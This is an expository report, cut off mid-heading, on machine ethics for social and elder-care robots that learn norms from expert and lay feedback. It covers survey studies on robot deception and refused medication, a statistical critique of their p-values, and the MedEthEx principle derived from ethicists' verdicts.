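# Machine ethics for social robots that learn norms from expert feedback

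## Social robots, norms and the idea of learning from experts

A social robot is designed mainly to interact with people, for example as a companion, tutor or care assistant. Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines whose own choices are ethically acceptable. To apply machine ethics to social robots, some researchers collect the judgements of ethicists, care workers or teachers and use them to build a program that chooses among a robot's possible actions. Most of these programs have run only in simulations or on laboratory prototypes, and the robots on sale use simpler methods.

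### What social robots do

In *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots*, Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2026) analysed 248 publications on the care of older people. They counted a machine as a social robot if its primary purpose was to mediate contact between people or to be an interaction partner itself, and if it had a physical body, which excludes on-screen avatars. The best-known examples in care homes are Paro, a robotic baby seal that people with dementia stroke for comfort, and Pepper, a humanoid that mostly runs bingo and memory games or leads exercises. Relatives and doctors also use telepresence robots, essentially a camera and screen on wheels, which they steer through the corridors remotely. In schools and therapy rooms, small humanoids tutor children or give autistic children a predictable partner for practising conversation.

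Private homes have become the larger market for companions. Intuition Robotics' ElliQ, which looks like a desk lamp beside a touch screen, starts conversations unprompted, asks how its owner slept and gives reminders about medicines. New York State has given it free to more than 900 older people, according to Origo's *Már a nyugdíjasokat is behálózta a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian news report. In South Korea, about 14,500 Hyodol dolls are in use, by the maker's count in Arab News' *In aging South Korea, AI dolls care for the elderly* (2026). They use ChatGPT to chat, and they remind their owners to eat and take their medicine. Semafor's *ChatGPT-powered dolls are becoming caregivers in South Korea* (2025) adds that they notify relatives when their sensors detect an emergency. In June 2026, ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) described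 home robots that are both helpful and lifelike as still mostly a pipe dream. The companions people live with talk, give reminders and pass on information, and each of these can go wrong without anyone being physically at risk.

### Why safety rules leave the choice open

Engineers know how to write rules against hitting people or blocking a doorway. These rules matter in a cluttered room full of frail people, but they often permit every option the robot has. Ramanayake and Nallur (2022), in *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots*, collected seven such situations from the literature and from informal talks with care workers, older patients and families. In one, a caller steers a telepresence robot towards a common room where some residents do not want strangers to see them. In another, a patient walks into the bathroom and tells a monitoring robot to stay outside. The robot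 could obey, follow, or wait somewhat longer than the patient's usual visit and then go in to check. The relevant values are privacy, autonomy and well-being, and the right balance may differ between a home that uses the robot for medical rounds and one that uses it for family calls.

One of the seven appears in much of the research on ethical care robots. Ramanayake and Nallur take it from Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Vincent Berenz, who built a robot around it. A robot reminds an older person to take a medicine, and the person declines. The robot can accept this and record it, remind the person again, perhaps several times, or tell a carer or doctor. Accepting the refusal respects the person's autonomy at some risk to their health, while telling someone protects their health but intrudes on their autonomy.

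The answer depends on the details. If missing a dose could kill the patient, there is a strong case for an alert after a few more reminders. If the medicine is a painkiller, the patient's wish matters more. Dementia complicates this, because respecting a patient's decision assumes that the patient is able to make one. An alert may also take a busy care worker away from someone who needs help more.

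Ordinary reminder software deals with the problem through settings. GrandCare's *Medication Reminders* describes a home-care system in which a refusal stops the prompts until the next scheduled medicine, and carers can choose to be notified whenever the user has not reported taking a dose. Whoever chooses the settings therefore answers the ethical question in advance. This may be adequate for one patient with one prescription, but it is less adequate for a robot that serves a whole ward or one whose owner's health changes. According to Leineweber and colleagues, the literature has not settled the general question of whether and when a social robot may act without consent to protect someone.

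### Norms and duties

A norm is a standard of what one should or may do in a situation. Social norms depend on shared expectations and disappear without them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, drawing on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, proposes that people follow such a norm because they prefer to conform if others do, and believe that others will. A moral norm is meant to hold whether or not people expect it, so humiliating a patient is wrong even on a ward where everyone is used to it. Many actions fall under both kinds of norm. For example, a robot that does not mention its owner's medication in front of a visitor is being polite and also protecting a confidence.

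Social norms can be very local. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, give the example of a new care-home employee who must learn the unwritten rules about where to walk without disturbing residents, when someone may change the television channel and how people queue for snacks. To test whether language models can pick up such rules, they placed a software newcomer in a simulated grid-world community with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm. For 200 steps the newcomer could watch the others and see a red cross appear on anyone who broke the rule. It then had to complete errands without a violation, and the best of seven language models did so in 55.3% of test episodes. The models could sometimes change their behaviour after being sanctioned themselves, but they learned little from seeing others sanctioned. A grid world is very different from a care home, but the result gives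 a practical reason to ask people what the rules are instead of leaving a robot to work them out by watching.

Moral norms are difficult for a different reason: they conflict. The most widely used concept for describing such conflicts in this field is the prima facie duty, a duty that holds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. It comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) calls it the most innovative element of his theory. 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross’s Ethics of “Prima Facie” Duties* (2023) explains that each such duty always has some moral weight, but none always has priority. Ross listed seven: keeping promises, making amends, gratitude, justice, doing good to others, improving oneself and not harming others. No formula exists for ranking them, so a person has to judge case by case.

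Respect for autonomy, the most important consideration when someone declines a pill, does not appear on Ross's list under that name. It comes from medical ethics, alongside beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm) and justice. Machine ethics has tended to take its structure from Ross and much of its content from medicine. To compare duties, a program also needs information about each action, usually its ethically relevant features. These are properties, such as harm or respect for autonomy, that count for or against the action. When a patient declines medicine, the features might be how much harm a missed dose would do and how far calling the doctor would override the patient's refusal.

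### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

The standard classification of machine ethics separates top-down designs, in which designers write in the ethics, from bottom-up designs, in which the machine learns it from examples or feedback. Hybrid designs combine the two. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) traces this classification to a 2005 paper by Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach.

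A recent top-down example is the care robot in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026). It assists people with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre and follows nine written rules of the form "if, then, unless". Under one rule, if the patient is not exercising during a training session, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest, unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case it offers encouragement. If it has already encouraged the patient, it asks through a screen how the patient would like to go on. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. Later exceptions take priority over earlier ones, so if a patient is both unmotivated and in pain, the robot alerts the nurse. The program that applies the rules wraps around the robot's ordinary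 control software. It resembles an ethical governor, a program layer that checks a robot's possible actions and permits, forbids or ranks them. De Sanctis and colleagues tested the program in simulation and, as a proof of concept, on a real robot, and found that it kept to the rules with negligible delay. These results are evidence that the rules run as written, but they do not establish whether the nine rules are the right ones.

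By contrast, nobody wrote down norms for Delphi, which is a language model rather than a robot. Its developers trained it on 1.7 million human judgements about everyday situations, and it predicts moral verdicts more accurately than standard language models do, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026). Learning norms this way makes Delphi flexible, but it also makes it hard to be sure that Delphi will behave ethically. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) argues that bottom-up learning in general cannot guarantee ethical behaviour. It recommends giving a robotic assistant a foundation of imposed principles, on which it then learns the expectations particular to its setting.

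*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) gives GenEth, a system that learns explicit rules from the input of ethics experts, as an example of a hybrid. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who developed GenEth, call such a rule a principle. A principle specifies which of two actions is ethically preferable. Other designs store the examples themselves as cases, each consisting of a described situation and an expert's verdict on it, and compare new situations with these cases.

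The classification is a little too coarse for this report, because experts can contribute to any of its categories. De Sanctis and colleagues, for example, wrote their rules by hand but revised them after outside experts had commented. Expert feedback here means any judgement by an ethicist or a professional from the robot's setting that is used to build or correct the robot's program. It can be a source of norms for both hand-written rules and learning algorithms.

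### Why designers turned to experts

There is no agreed ethical theory to program into a robot, which would be the most obvious alternative to learning from experts. Tolmeijer and colleagues, who surveyed 48 ethical machines, describe the main candidates and the practical problems with each. A consequentialist robot would compare the outcomes of nagging and not nagging, which requires a common measure for a patient's health and a patient's irritation. A deontological robot would follow duties, which can conflict. A virtue-ethical robot would imitate a person of good character, so its designers would have to agree on who that is. Particularists doubt that general principles can do justice to individual situations. People who disagree about theory may still agree that a robot should report a refused heart medicine but not a refused painkiller. That possibility is much of the appeal of expert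 verdicts, because a designer can collect agreement about cases without waiting for agreement about theory.

Rules written in advance also need an amendment for every exception, as Tolmeijer and colleagues note, and so become extremely long. Setting priorities among rules helps only if the designers thought of all the relevant rules beforehand. The training rule above already has three exceptions, and De Sanctis and colleagues leave severe physical problems to a different part of the robot's software.

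Learning from whatever people happen to do or say avoids the drafting problem, but large collections of behaviour and opinion include bad behaviour and prejudice. Leineweber and colleagues report the argument that robots might help patients by treating them consistently, regardless of age, race or gender, whereas human carers may be biased. A robot that learned by copying biased carers would lose that advantage.

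So whom should a designer ask? The candidates differ in what they are supposed to know:

- An ethicist is a person trained in moral philosophy or applied ethics. Ethicists should be able to say which features of a situation matter morally, spot inconsistency between verdicts and give reasons that carry over to new cases. They may know little about a night shift.
- A domain expert has professional experience of the robot's setting, as a care worker, therapist or teacher has. Such people know which missed doses are dangerous, how long help takes to arrive and when an interruption does harm. Their sense of what is acceptable may owe something to staffing and habit.
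- Laypeople include the robot's users, their relatives and the general public. Users are the best authority on what they themselves want, and a community's members on what it expects. None of this makes them good judges of a conflict between other people's interests.

The Hyodol doll shows how much these perspectives can differ. The company's head, Kim Ji-hee, wrote its scripts based on interviews in which many older people spoke fondly of parental or mentor figures, and designed the doll as a grandchild that depends on its owner. It greets a returning user by saying "I waited for you all day". Users quoted by Arab News find the doll a great comfort. A nurse who recommends it has seen depression ease, but worries that families may visit less. An ethicist would probably ask whether a machine should tell a lonely person that it has been waiting. Each of these responses has merit, and whether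 the ethicist's training gives that opinion any special authority is disputed.

### How far such programs have got by 2026

In August 2022, Ramanayake and Nallur reported finding no evidence of ethical reasoning in commercial elder-care robots, although some prototypes addressed the problems they were considering. Whether that is still true depends on what counts as reasoning. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite a useful distinction made by the philosopher James Moor. An implicit ethical agent, such as an autopilot, is safe because its makers designed it to be, while an explicit ethical agent uses ethical knowledge or reasoning to make decisions.

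ElliQ is the best-documented test of the 2022 finding. *Negotiating independence* (Oitzman and Demaitre, 2026) describes three layers of protection in the robot: the filters that come with commercial language models, a "proprietary ethics model", and hard-coded rules that keep the robot supportive in tone and open about being an AI. The ethics model is described as intercepting medical advice and watching for sensitive topics, such as a mental health crisis, for which it supplies scripted, legally approved resources. That makes it a filter with some ethical content. It could be the visible part of something more elaborate, but nothing in the description involves weighing one duty against another. On this evidence, the 2022 finding needs only an amendment. A product on sale now has explicit ethical safeguards, but programs that compare duties or expert cases remain in the laboratory.

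Most of the ethical work on ElliQ happens among its developers. In *Building a companion*, Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026) studied Intuition Robotics' internal and public guidance. Two of them work for the company, one as its chief executive, so their account is partly an insider's view. The founder drafted principles in 2016, before there was a product, and the team revised them as questions came up, such as whether a relative who pays for the robot has a claim on the data it gathers. The team preferred a shared code to an internal "ethics police" that would have to approve every feature. A second document sets out the robot's character, including what it must never say even if the user asks. The current code, in the company's *Building responsible AI*, has six principles and commits the company to limiting how often the robot initiates interaction each day and to encouraging contact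 with other people. There is little outside guidance to judge such a code against, since Leineweber and colleagues found no relevant standards for social robots in care.

For medicines, the company relies mainly on consent. Relatives can suggest a reminder through an app, Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Connect*, but the user has to approve it. The relatives can then see whether the user takes the medicine. On the ElliQ website, the company promises that the robot will tell a family contact about changes such as pain only with the user's explicit consent. It also describes the product as unsuitable for people with severe cognitive impairment, so it avoids the hardest version of the dilemma. Oitzman and Demaitre report that even goals recommended by clinicians need the user's agreement, but Berlinger and colleagues describe an exception. Once a user has connected ElliQ to health professionals,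 those professionals set some of the goals, including medication instructions. If the user refuses a tablet months after agreeing to that connection, a policy of consent doesn't settle whether the earlier agreement or the later refusal should count.

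## How the judgements are collected

The form of a question limits what a robot's program can learn from an expert's answer. Researchers working on social robots have mostly used online questionnaires, along with some focus groups and workshops. The studies below had between six and 300 participants.

### Five kinds of answer

Suppose an older person declines to take a heart tablet. A designer who wants an expert's view of what the robot should do could ask for it in several ways.

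| Question | What the answer provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no: may the robot tell the doctor? | A verdict that a program can apply directly | The reason, and how close the decision was |
| Rating: how acceptable is telling the doctor, from 1 to 7? | A degree of approval | A line between permitted and forbidden; people also use scales differently |
| Ranking: put accepting, reminding and telling in order | The best of the options on offer | The distance between them, and whether even the best is acceptable |
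| Verdict with reason: may the robot tell the doctor, and why? | The features behind the verdict, and sometimes what would change it | Uniform data, since somebody has to interpret the text |
| Named theory: what would a utilitarian do? | An application of the theory to the case | The expert's own opinion |

Letting a program act on experts' rankings can be risky. An expert who finds every option unacceptable still has to rank one first, so a program that always takes the top-ranked action may do something that nobody approved of. Letting experts tick every permissible action avoids this, but then all the ticked actions count as equally good.

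Questions about a named theory are useful for building a robot that follows that theory. An ethicist who rejects utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, can still work out what it recommends. A robot that acts on the answer follows utilitarianism as that ethicist understands it, and the ethicist may think the robot is behaving badly.

In all five formats, the expert's judgement depends on how much detail the question gives. If the question mentions only that a patient refused a tablet, the expert has to imagine the illness, the patient's state of mind and the robot, so two experts may disagree just because they imagined different patients.

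### The 2020 surveys on deception

A team from Georgia Tech and Penn State used the named-theory format in one of the few studies to ask ethicists and laypeople about the same situations. In January 2020 it collected answers from 100 adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. It then invited 30 ethics experts and received 22 valid responses in February, according to Chen, Arkin and colleagues in *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*. The experts had to be philosophy professors who taught ethics, a criterion the team calls imperfect in *A Robot Ethics Dilemma*. They did not need any experience of looking after older people or children.

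*Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2022) compares the answers about two situations. In one, an older adult learning to sort pills into a container becomes frustrated, and the instructor could use false encouragement to keep them going. In the other, a child becomes frustrated while playing the board game Connect Four, and the adult could lose on purpose or let the child cheat. Mistakes in sorting pills can make someone ill, unlike mistakes in the game. How well the learner or player was doing also varied between questions.

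The laypeople gave their own opinions, which the team calls folk morality. The experts did not. As *Informing a Robot Ethics Architecture through Folk and Expert Morality* explains, they judged what decision would result if a person used a particular ethical framework. There were five frameworks:

- utilitarianism
- Kantian ethics, which centres on duty and respect for persons
- social justice theory, based on John Rawls
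- the ethics of care, which starts from relationships and people's needs
- virtue ethics

The team chose this format because it wanted a robot that could draw on several frameworks. Chen and colleagues turned the survey answers into probabilities that a small humanoid would deceive or tell the truth.

The main finding was that folk morality and most of the frameworks were conservative about deceiving the older adult when both the adult and the child were performing badly. Social justice theory was the exception among the five. This doesn't show that ethicists and the public agreed, because the two groups answered different questions. The data would look the same whether the ethicists all thought false encouragement harmless or all thought it wrong.

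### What the p-values imply

To compare the two situations, the team used the McNemar test, which is meant for yes-or-no answers that the same people give to two questions. Anyone who accepts deception in both situations, or rejects it in both, drops out of the calculation. That leaves *b* people who accept deceiving the child but not the older adult, and *c* people who do the reverse. If the situation makes no difference, each of these people is equally likely to fall on either side, as with a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one. In the exact version of the test, with *n* = *b* + *c*, it is

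p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m)],

where *m* is the smaller of *b* and *c*, and C(n,k) is the number of ways of choosing *k* people from *n*. When everyone falls on the same side, this reduces to 2 × (1/2)ⁿ.

The formula makes it possible to work backwards from a published p-value to the number of people behind it. One of the p-values in the team's results is 0.0625, which is 2 × (1/2)⁵. This fits five experts who answered differently for the two situations, all in the same direction. Other published values also point to very small groups:

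| Published p-value | Split that gives this value | People whose answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 to 0 | 3 |
| 0.2188 | 5 to 1 | 6 |
| 0.125 | 4 to 0, or 6 to 1 | 4 or 7 |
| 0.0625 | 5 to 0 | 5 |
| 0.03125 | 6 to 0 | 6 |
| 0.0078 | 8 to 0 | 8 |

Another p-value, 0.0323, matches no possible split and may be a misprint for 0.0313. Results are conventionally called significant when p is below 0.05, so a 6-to-0 split is significant but a 5-to-0 split is not. One philosopher's judgement can therefore determine whether a theory appears to distinguish between the pill sorter and the child.

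The number of tests is also a problem. The team ran twelve, and if there were no real differences and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 46%. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 12, or about 0.004. Reaching that threshold would take at least nine experts, even if they all moved the same way. A p-value above it doesn't show that a theory treats the two situations alike, because a test on so few people would miss all but the largest differences.

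The experts could also answer "uncertain", and did so in 22% of answers in one set and 38% in the other. The team dropped these answers from the analysis. The test needs two answers from each person, so a single "uncertain" removes that person from the comparison. The omission also affects the robot, because a program built from the remaining answers would treat the theory as more decisive than the experts found it. When a professor of ethics cannot tell what Kantian ethics implies about praising a frustrated pill sorter, the most likely explanation is that the theory does not settle the matter or that the description gives too little detail.

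### The follow-up with laypeople

Both situations in 2020 described people interacting with other people. In *From HHI to HRI*, Borenstein, Cruz and colleagues (2023) call it largely an open question whether the findings apply to robots. To investigate, Cruz, Chen and colleagues, in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, ran three more surveys on Mechanical Turk in early 2023, this time without experts. The first survey described a human deceiver (86 usable respondents), the second described a robot (82), and the third added videos of the robot (78). The researchers asked respondents for a yes or no answer, a confidence rating on a five-point scale and a written reason. They also added two situations, a board game with an older adult and a swimming lesson in which the teacher falsely promises to catch a child who jumps into the pool.

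| Share of answers accepting deception | Human, text | Robot, text | Robot, with video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older adult sorting pills | 24% | 14% | 23% |
| Child learning to swim | 29% | 18% | 33% (no video) |
| Older adult playing a game | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Child playing a game | 71% | 51% | 51% |

Cruz and colleagues report no difference between human and robot deceivers in the text surveys. That is hard to reconcile with the last row, where acceptance falls by 20 percentage points when the adult who lets a child win is replaced by a robot. The percentages also count answers, and each person gave several. The 86 people in the first survey gave 613 answers about pill sorting, which the statistical test treats as independent. Treating them this way hardly matters for pill sorting, because the majority against lying to the pill sorter is so large, but it makes the narrower results for games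 less reliable.

In other respects the follow-up is a clear improvement. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, applied a Bonferroni correction and published the counts behind each McNemar test. When the learner was calm and doing well, 26 people in the first survey accepted deceiving the swimming child but not the pill sorter, and seven did the reverse (p = 0.0009). That makes 33 people whose answers differed, compared with five or six in many of the expert comparisons. The result still doesn't show that age was the reason. Cruz and colleagues warn that trivial features of the descriptions, such as the word "game", which appears only in the low-risk situations, could affect the answers.

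The written reasons contain information that the verdicts lack. Most people who opposed all false encouragement from a robot during pill sorting cited the danger of a fatal mistake. For the swimming lesson with a human teacher, the main objections were lasting trauma and loss of trust in adults. A program that stored only "no" for both could not infer that practising with sweets instead of tablets might change the first verdict, or that adding a lifeguard might not change the second. But collecting reasons was laborious. The researchers discarded between 8% and 34% of the written responses, depending on the situation, and two analysts initially disagreed about how to classify roughly a quarter of the rest.

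### Asking the people affected

In a call for survey participants on Robohub, a robotics news site, some researchers argue that developers looking for rules for care robots should start by asking patients, families, caregivers and health professionals, rather than academics, including ethicists. One survey of this kind described a patient called Annie who refuses her medicine. The researchers varied what would happen to her without it, from mildly impaired vision to acute schizophrenia. Respondents ranked twelve robot actions by how far they intruded on her privacy or autonomy, then marked the actions they considered permissible for each of eight conditions. The mildest actions included accepting the refusal, and the harshest was restraining Annie and giving her the medicine by force.

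The 223 respondents agreed only moderately on the rankings. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), they scored 0.37 for privacy and 0.64 for autonomy. Taking these differences into account did not make their views on permissibility any more uniform, so people who ranked the actions alike could still disagree about where to draw the line. For about half of the combinations of action and condition, however, more than 75% gave the same verdict. From these the researchers derived five rules:

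- The robot should always repeat the request.
- It should never restrain a patient.
- If the patient would develop acute schizophrenia, it should not simply do nothing.
- For severe conditions, it should record the refusal and inform the doctor or a trusted person.
- For less severe conditions, it should not restrict the patient's autonomy.

The respondents thought that repeating a request posed little threat to autonomy, although some machine ethics researchers count it as a violation. They did not agree on whether to notify anyone about a mild condition, so their answers did not yield a rule.

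This survey probably doesn't count as asking the people affected, because the respondents were American Mechanical Turk workers with a median age of 34, and few worked in health care. Nurses and older patients might well object to some of the five rules, particularly the first, since a robot that always asks again can become a nuisance. Still, the survey shows that a designer can get usable limits from people who disagree about much else, if the questions are about specific actions.

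### Reasons that respondents share

N-Reasons, a survey platform from the University of British Columbia, collects reasons and lets respondents share the work of sorting them with analysts. Respondents answer yes, no or neutral, then either write a reason or vote for one that an earlier respondent wrote. New reasons become rarer as the list grows. This may mean that the list is nearly complete, but it could also be because clicking is much easier than writing.

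*Survey-Based Discussions on Morally Contentious Applications of Interactive Robotics* (Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos, 2011) compares experts and laypeople among 300 people who used the platform. The experts were academics in philosophy, robotics and robot ethics, a broader group than the ethicists of 2020. Some experts saw only the reasons of other experts, some laypeople saw only those of other laypeople, and a third group mixed the two. One question, about a Japanese robot that helps to bathe older people, asked whether robots should replace humans for some tasks in physical care. Of the 298 people who answered, 66% said yes, 7% said no and 26% were neutral.

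People had two main reasons for voting "yes". In 43% of the "yes" votes, they expected better care, with more privacy and independence for the person in the bath. In another 43%, they valued the robot as an efficient response to staff shortages and physical strain. In 83% of the "no" votes, people thought a robot's care was inferior to a human's, often because it lacks affection or human contact. The neutral votes may be the most useful to a designer, because in 20% of them people said the answer depended on the older person's own choice. A robot could act on that reason by asking first, but it could not act on a neutral vote given without a reason.

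Moon and colleagues found no distinct differences between the three groups, either here or in two questions about military drones. The most popular reasons appeared in all three groups, though not always in the same order. One exception was the view that a bathing robot should assist human carers without replacing them. It accounted for 23% of neutral votes and came only from the group without experts. Unlike the 2020 surveys, this study compares opinions with opinions, so it is better evidence that academics and laypeople think alike. But the comparison is informal, and the question was whether to use such a robot. Experts and laypeople might agree on that but disagree about what the robot should do when someone refuses a bath.

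Moon also took part in a project that began with survey answers and led to a working robot. Moon's *What should a robot do?* (Robohub, 2014) describes a delivery robot that needs a lift somebody else is using or waiting for. In twelve versions of this situation, eight people ranked four possible behaviours: give way, do nothing, insist on taking the lift, or explain the errand and ask whether the person is in a hurry. The versions differed in whether the mail was urgent, whether the person was inside the lift or waiting for it, and whether the person was empty-handed, carrying something heavy or in a wheelchair.

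The respondents preferred the conversation when the mail was urgent and wanted the robot to give way when it was not. Nothing else changed the top choice, so the twelve versions produced only two instructions. The researchers then used the rankings to train a laboratory robot, a PR2, to pick the preferred behaviour. The Open Roboethics initiative's *If a robot can't share the elevator, should it yield?* presents this as a way to build stakeholders' moral and social norms into a robot's design. The pilot shows that rankings can be turned into robot behaviour, but with only eight respondents it gives little evidence of what the users of any particular building would want. A person in a wheelchair, for example, might disagree that the wheelchair should make no difference.

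### Focus groups and workshops

Questionnaires rely on the designer already knowing which features and options to mention. Researchers can check this in focus groups and workshops, where participants are free to change the question. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, first reviewed 43 publications and listed 24 ethical topics under nine values. They then invited 14 experts in the philosophy and ethics of technology to discuss the list. Six agreed to take part, in two online groups lasting about two hours each. So that the list would not influence them, the experts saw it only after looking for values in four fictional scenarios about care, autism therapy, education and the home.

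After the discussions, the list had 26 topics under eight values. One change separated agency, which covers a person's physical freedom and dependence, from autonomy, which covers emotional attachment and manipulation. In the first list, a robot that blocks a doorway and a robot that flatters its owner into obedience would both have come under empowerment. The new list puts the blocked doorway under agency and the flattery under autonomy, which is useful because the remedies are different. Abbo and colleagues describe the result as a simplified aid for designers. It identifies what to look for but contains no verdicts, so it could supply a later survey with the ethically relevant features but not the answers. Six volunteers, all from Europe, are a small basis for a list of values meant for the whole field.

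For *Who Owns The Robot?*, Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues consulted a wider group than experts. They held three workshops at the University of Cambridge on robots that coach people in mental wellbeing. The participants were six visitors to a science festival, twelve attendees of a conference for women in computer science, and four researchers in the history and philosophy of science. They met a robot or watched a video of one, then wrote their concerns on a worksheet with prompts on topics such as physical safety, data and emotions. The team drew four questions from the 22 worksheets and their own notes: whether the robot is safe and how anyone can know, who it is built for and with, who owns the robot and its data, and why a robot should do the job at all.

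One humanities researcher imagined how disappointing it would be to explain who you are again to a robot that had supported you. A festival visitor worried that people would become attached to the robot, trust it too much and give away personal information. Earlier studies cited by Axelsson and colleagues suggest that domain experts and users also notice different advantages. Professional coaches valued a robot's reliability and consistency, while prospective users valued its accessibility and the absence of judgement. A designer who consulted only the coaches might build a robot that consistently corrects every lapse, and lose the qualities that users valued.

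## Learning a general principle from ethicists' verdicts

Ethicists' verdicts cover only the situations they were asked about, and a working robot soon meets others. One solution is to find a general rule behind the verdicts and have the robot apply it. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, have worked on this idea, and their project's website, Machine Ethics, lists work from 2004 to 2022. The project's main products are MedEthEx, an adviser for health workers; GenEth, a tool for deriving principles in any field; and a prototype elder-care robot.

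The earliest program on the list, Jeremy, followed Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and used no expert verdicts. For each person affected by an action, the user estimated the pleasure on a scale from −2 to 2 and its likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplied the two numbers for each person and added up the results. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, think a machine could do these sums at least as well as a person. But most ethicists reject the theory, which can permit killing one person to save five. The team therefore turned to W. D. Ross's prima facie duties. These came with no procedure for settling conflicts between them, and the team objected that people could then rationalise whatever they felt like doing. So they extracted a procedure from cases on which ethicists agree.

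### Four refusals in MedEthEx

MedEthEx deals with one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommended. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties from medical ethics bear on the choice: non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy.

The ethicist scores each action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for the fullest satisfaction. An action that will probably lead to severe, preventable harm scores −2 for non-maleficence, and one that will probably prevent such harm scores 2. For autonomy, trying again after a patient's refusal always scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores 2 if it is fully autonomous and 1 if the worker doubts that it is, for example because the patient is in pain, short of money or misinformed.

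Each action thus becomes a tuple, an ordered list of whole numbers. A case compares two actions, and the program stores it as the preferable action's tuple minus the other's. In the first training case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs and will probably die. Accepting the refusal scores (−2, −2, 2), and trying again to persuade the patient scores (2, 2, −1). The verdict is to accept, so the case is stored as (−4, −4, 3). Swapping the two actions gives (4, 4, −3), a negative case, which must not satisfy the principle.

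| Refusal | Verdict | Difference (harm avoided, benefit, autonomy) |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for a probably fatal infection, on religious grounds | Accept | (−4, −4, 3) |
| Medicine to ease the symptoms of a virus, because of a false rumour | Accept | (0, −2, 2) |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, in the mistaken belief that the cancer has gone | Try again | (2, 2, −2) |
| Safe surgery to remove a large facial growth, probably because of depression | Try again | (0, 4, −2) |

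From these four cases and their reversals, MedEthEx learned a principle with four clauses. Each clause sets a lower bound on how the first action must compare with the second on each duty. The first action is ethically preferable if it meets all the bounds in at least one clause:

| Clause | Harm avoided | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | any | at least 3 |
| 2 | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
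| 3 | at least 1 | any | at least −2 |
| 4 | any | at least 3 | at least −2 |

In words, the health worker should try again only if the refusal is not fully autonomous and either some harm or a large loss of benefit is at stake. A difference of 3 in autonomy arises only when the refusal is fully autonomous, so under clause 1 the health worker should accept every such refusal, however much the patient stands to lose.

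Anderson and colleagues stress that four training cases were enough to settle all 18 possible cases, which combine three levels of harm, three levels of benefit and two kinds of refusal. But most of the other 14 verdicts need no machine learning. If a worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal when the patient's life is at stake, the same surely goes for the eight fully autonomous refusals with less at stake. Similar reasoning settles four more cases. Only two verdicts go beyond the training cases. In both, the refusal is not fully autonomous, the patient risks some or severe harm but loses no benefit, and MedEthEx's answer is to try again. The chemotherapy case is the only training case with both harm and a refusal that is not fully autonomous, but it also involved a loss of benefit, so it cannot show that harm alone is enough to justify trying again.

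The two extra verdicts matter because Anderson and colleagues read the principle as support for Ross's view that avoiding harm carries more weight than doing good. The four cases don't establish this, since they fit equally well with a rule that treats harm and benefit alike, under which the worker tries again if either is large or if both are moderate. The principle gives harm more weight because the program selects clauses that constrain as few duties as possible where it can. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that other sets of clauses would fit. Ross may well be right, but supporting his view would require a verdict on a patient who risks harm and nothing else.

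The verdicts in MedEthEx came from a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views the team says reflect a general consensus. The team assumed this consensus rather than measuring it.

### Why the duties have no fixed weights

Anderson and colleagues rejected a simpler program that would give each duty a weight, multiply each difference by its weight and choose the action with the higher total. They did so because no set of weights can reproduce the verdicts, even for the four cases alone.

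With suitable weights, the total for every case would be positive. Adding the antibiotic case to twice the chemotherapy case gives

(−4, −4, 3) + 2 × (2, 2, −2) = (0, 0, −1).

Sums of positive totals are positive, so the weight of autonomy would have to be negative. Adding twice the virus case to the surgery case gives

2 × (0, −2, 2) + (0, 4, −2) = (0, 0, 2),

so the weight of autonomy would also have to be positive. No weight can be both.

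However, the proof holds only for the numbers the team chose. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 8 for autonomy instead of 2, weights of 4 for avoiding harm, 2 for benefit and 3 for autonomy would reproduce MedEthEx's answers in all 18 cases. The ethicist knows that overriding a clear-headed refusal is much worse than questioning a confused one, but that doesn't settle whether the ratio should be 2 to 1 or 8 to 1. The argument for using clauses instead of weights therefore depends partly on a scale that the team could have chosen differently.

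### How GenEth builds a principle

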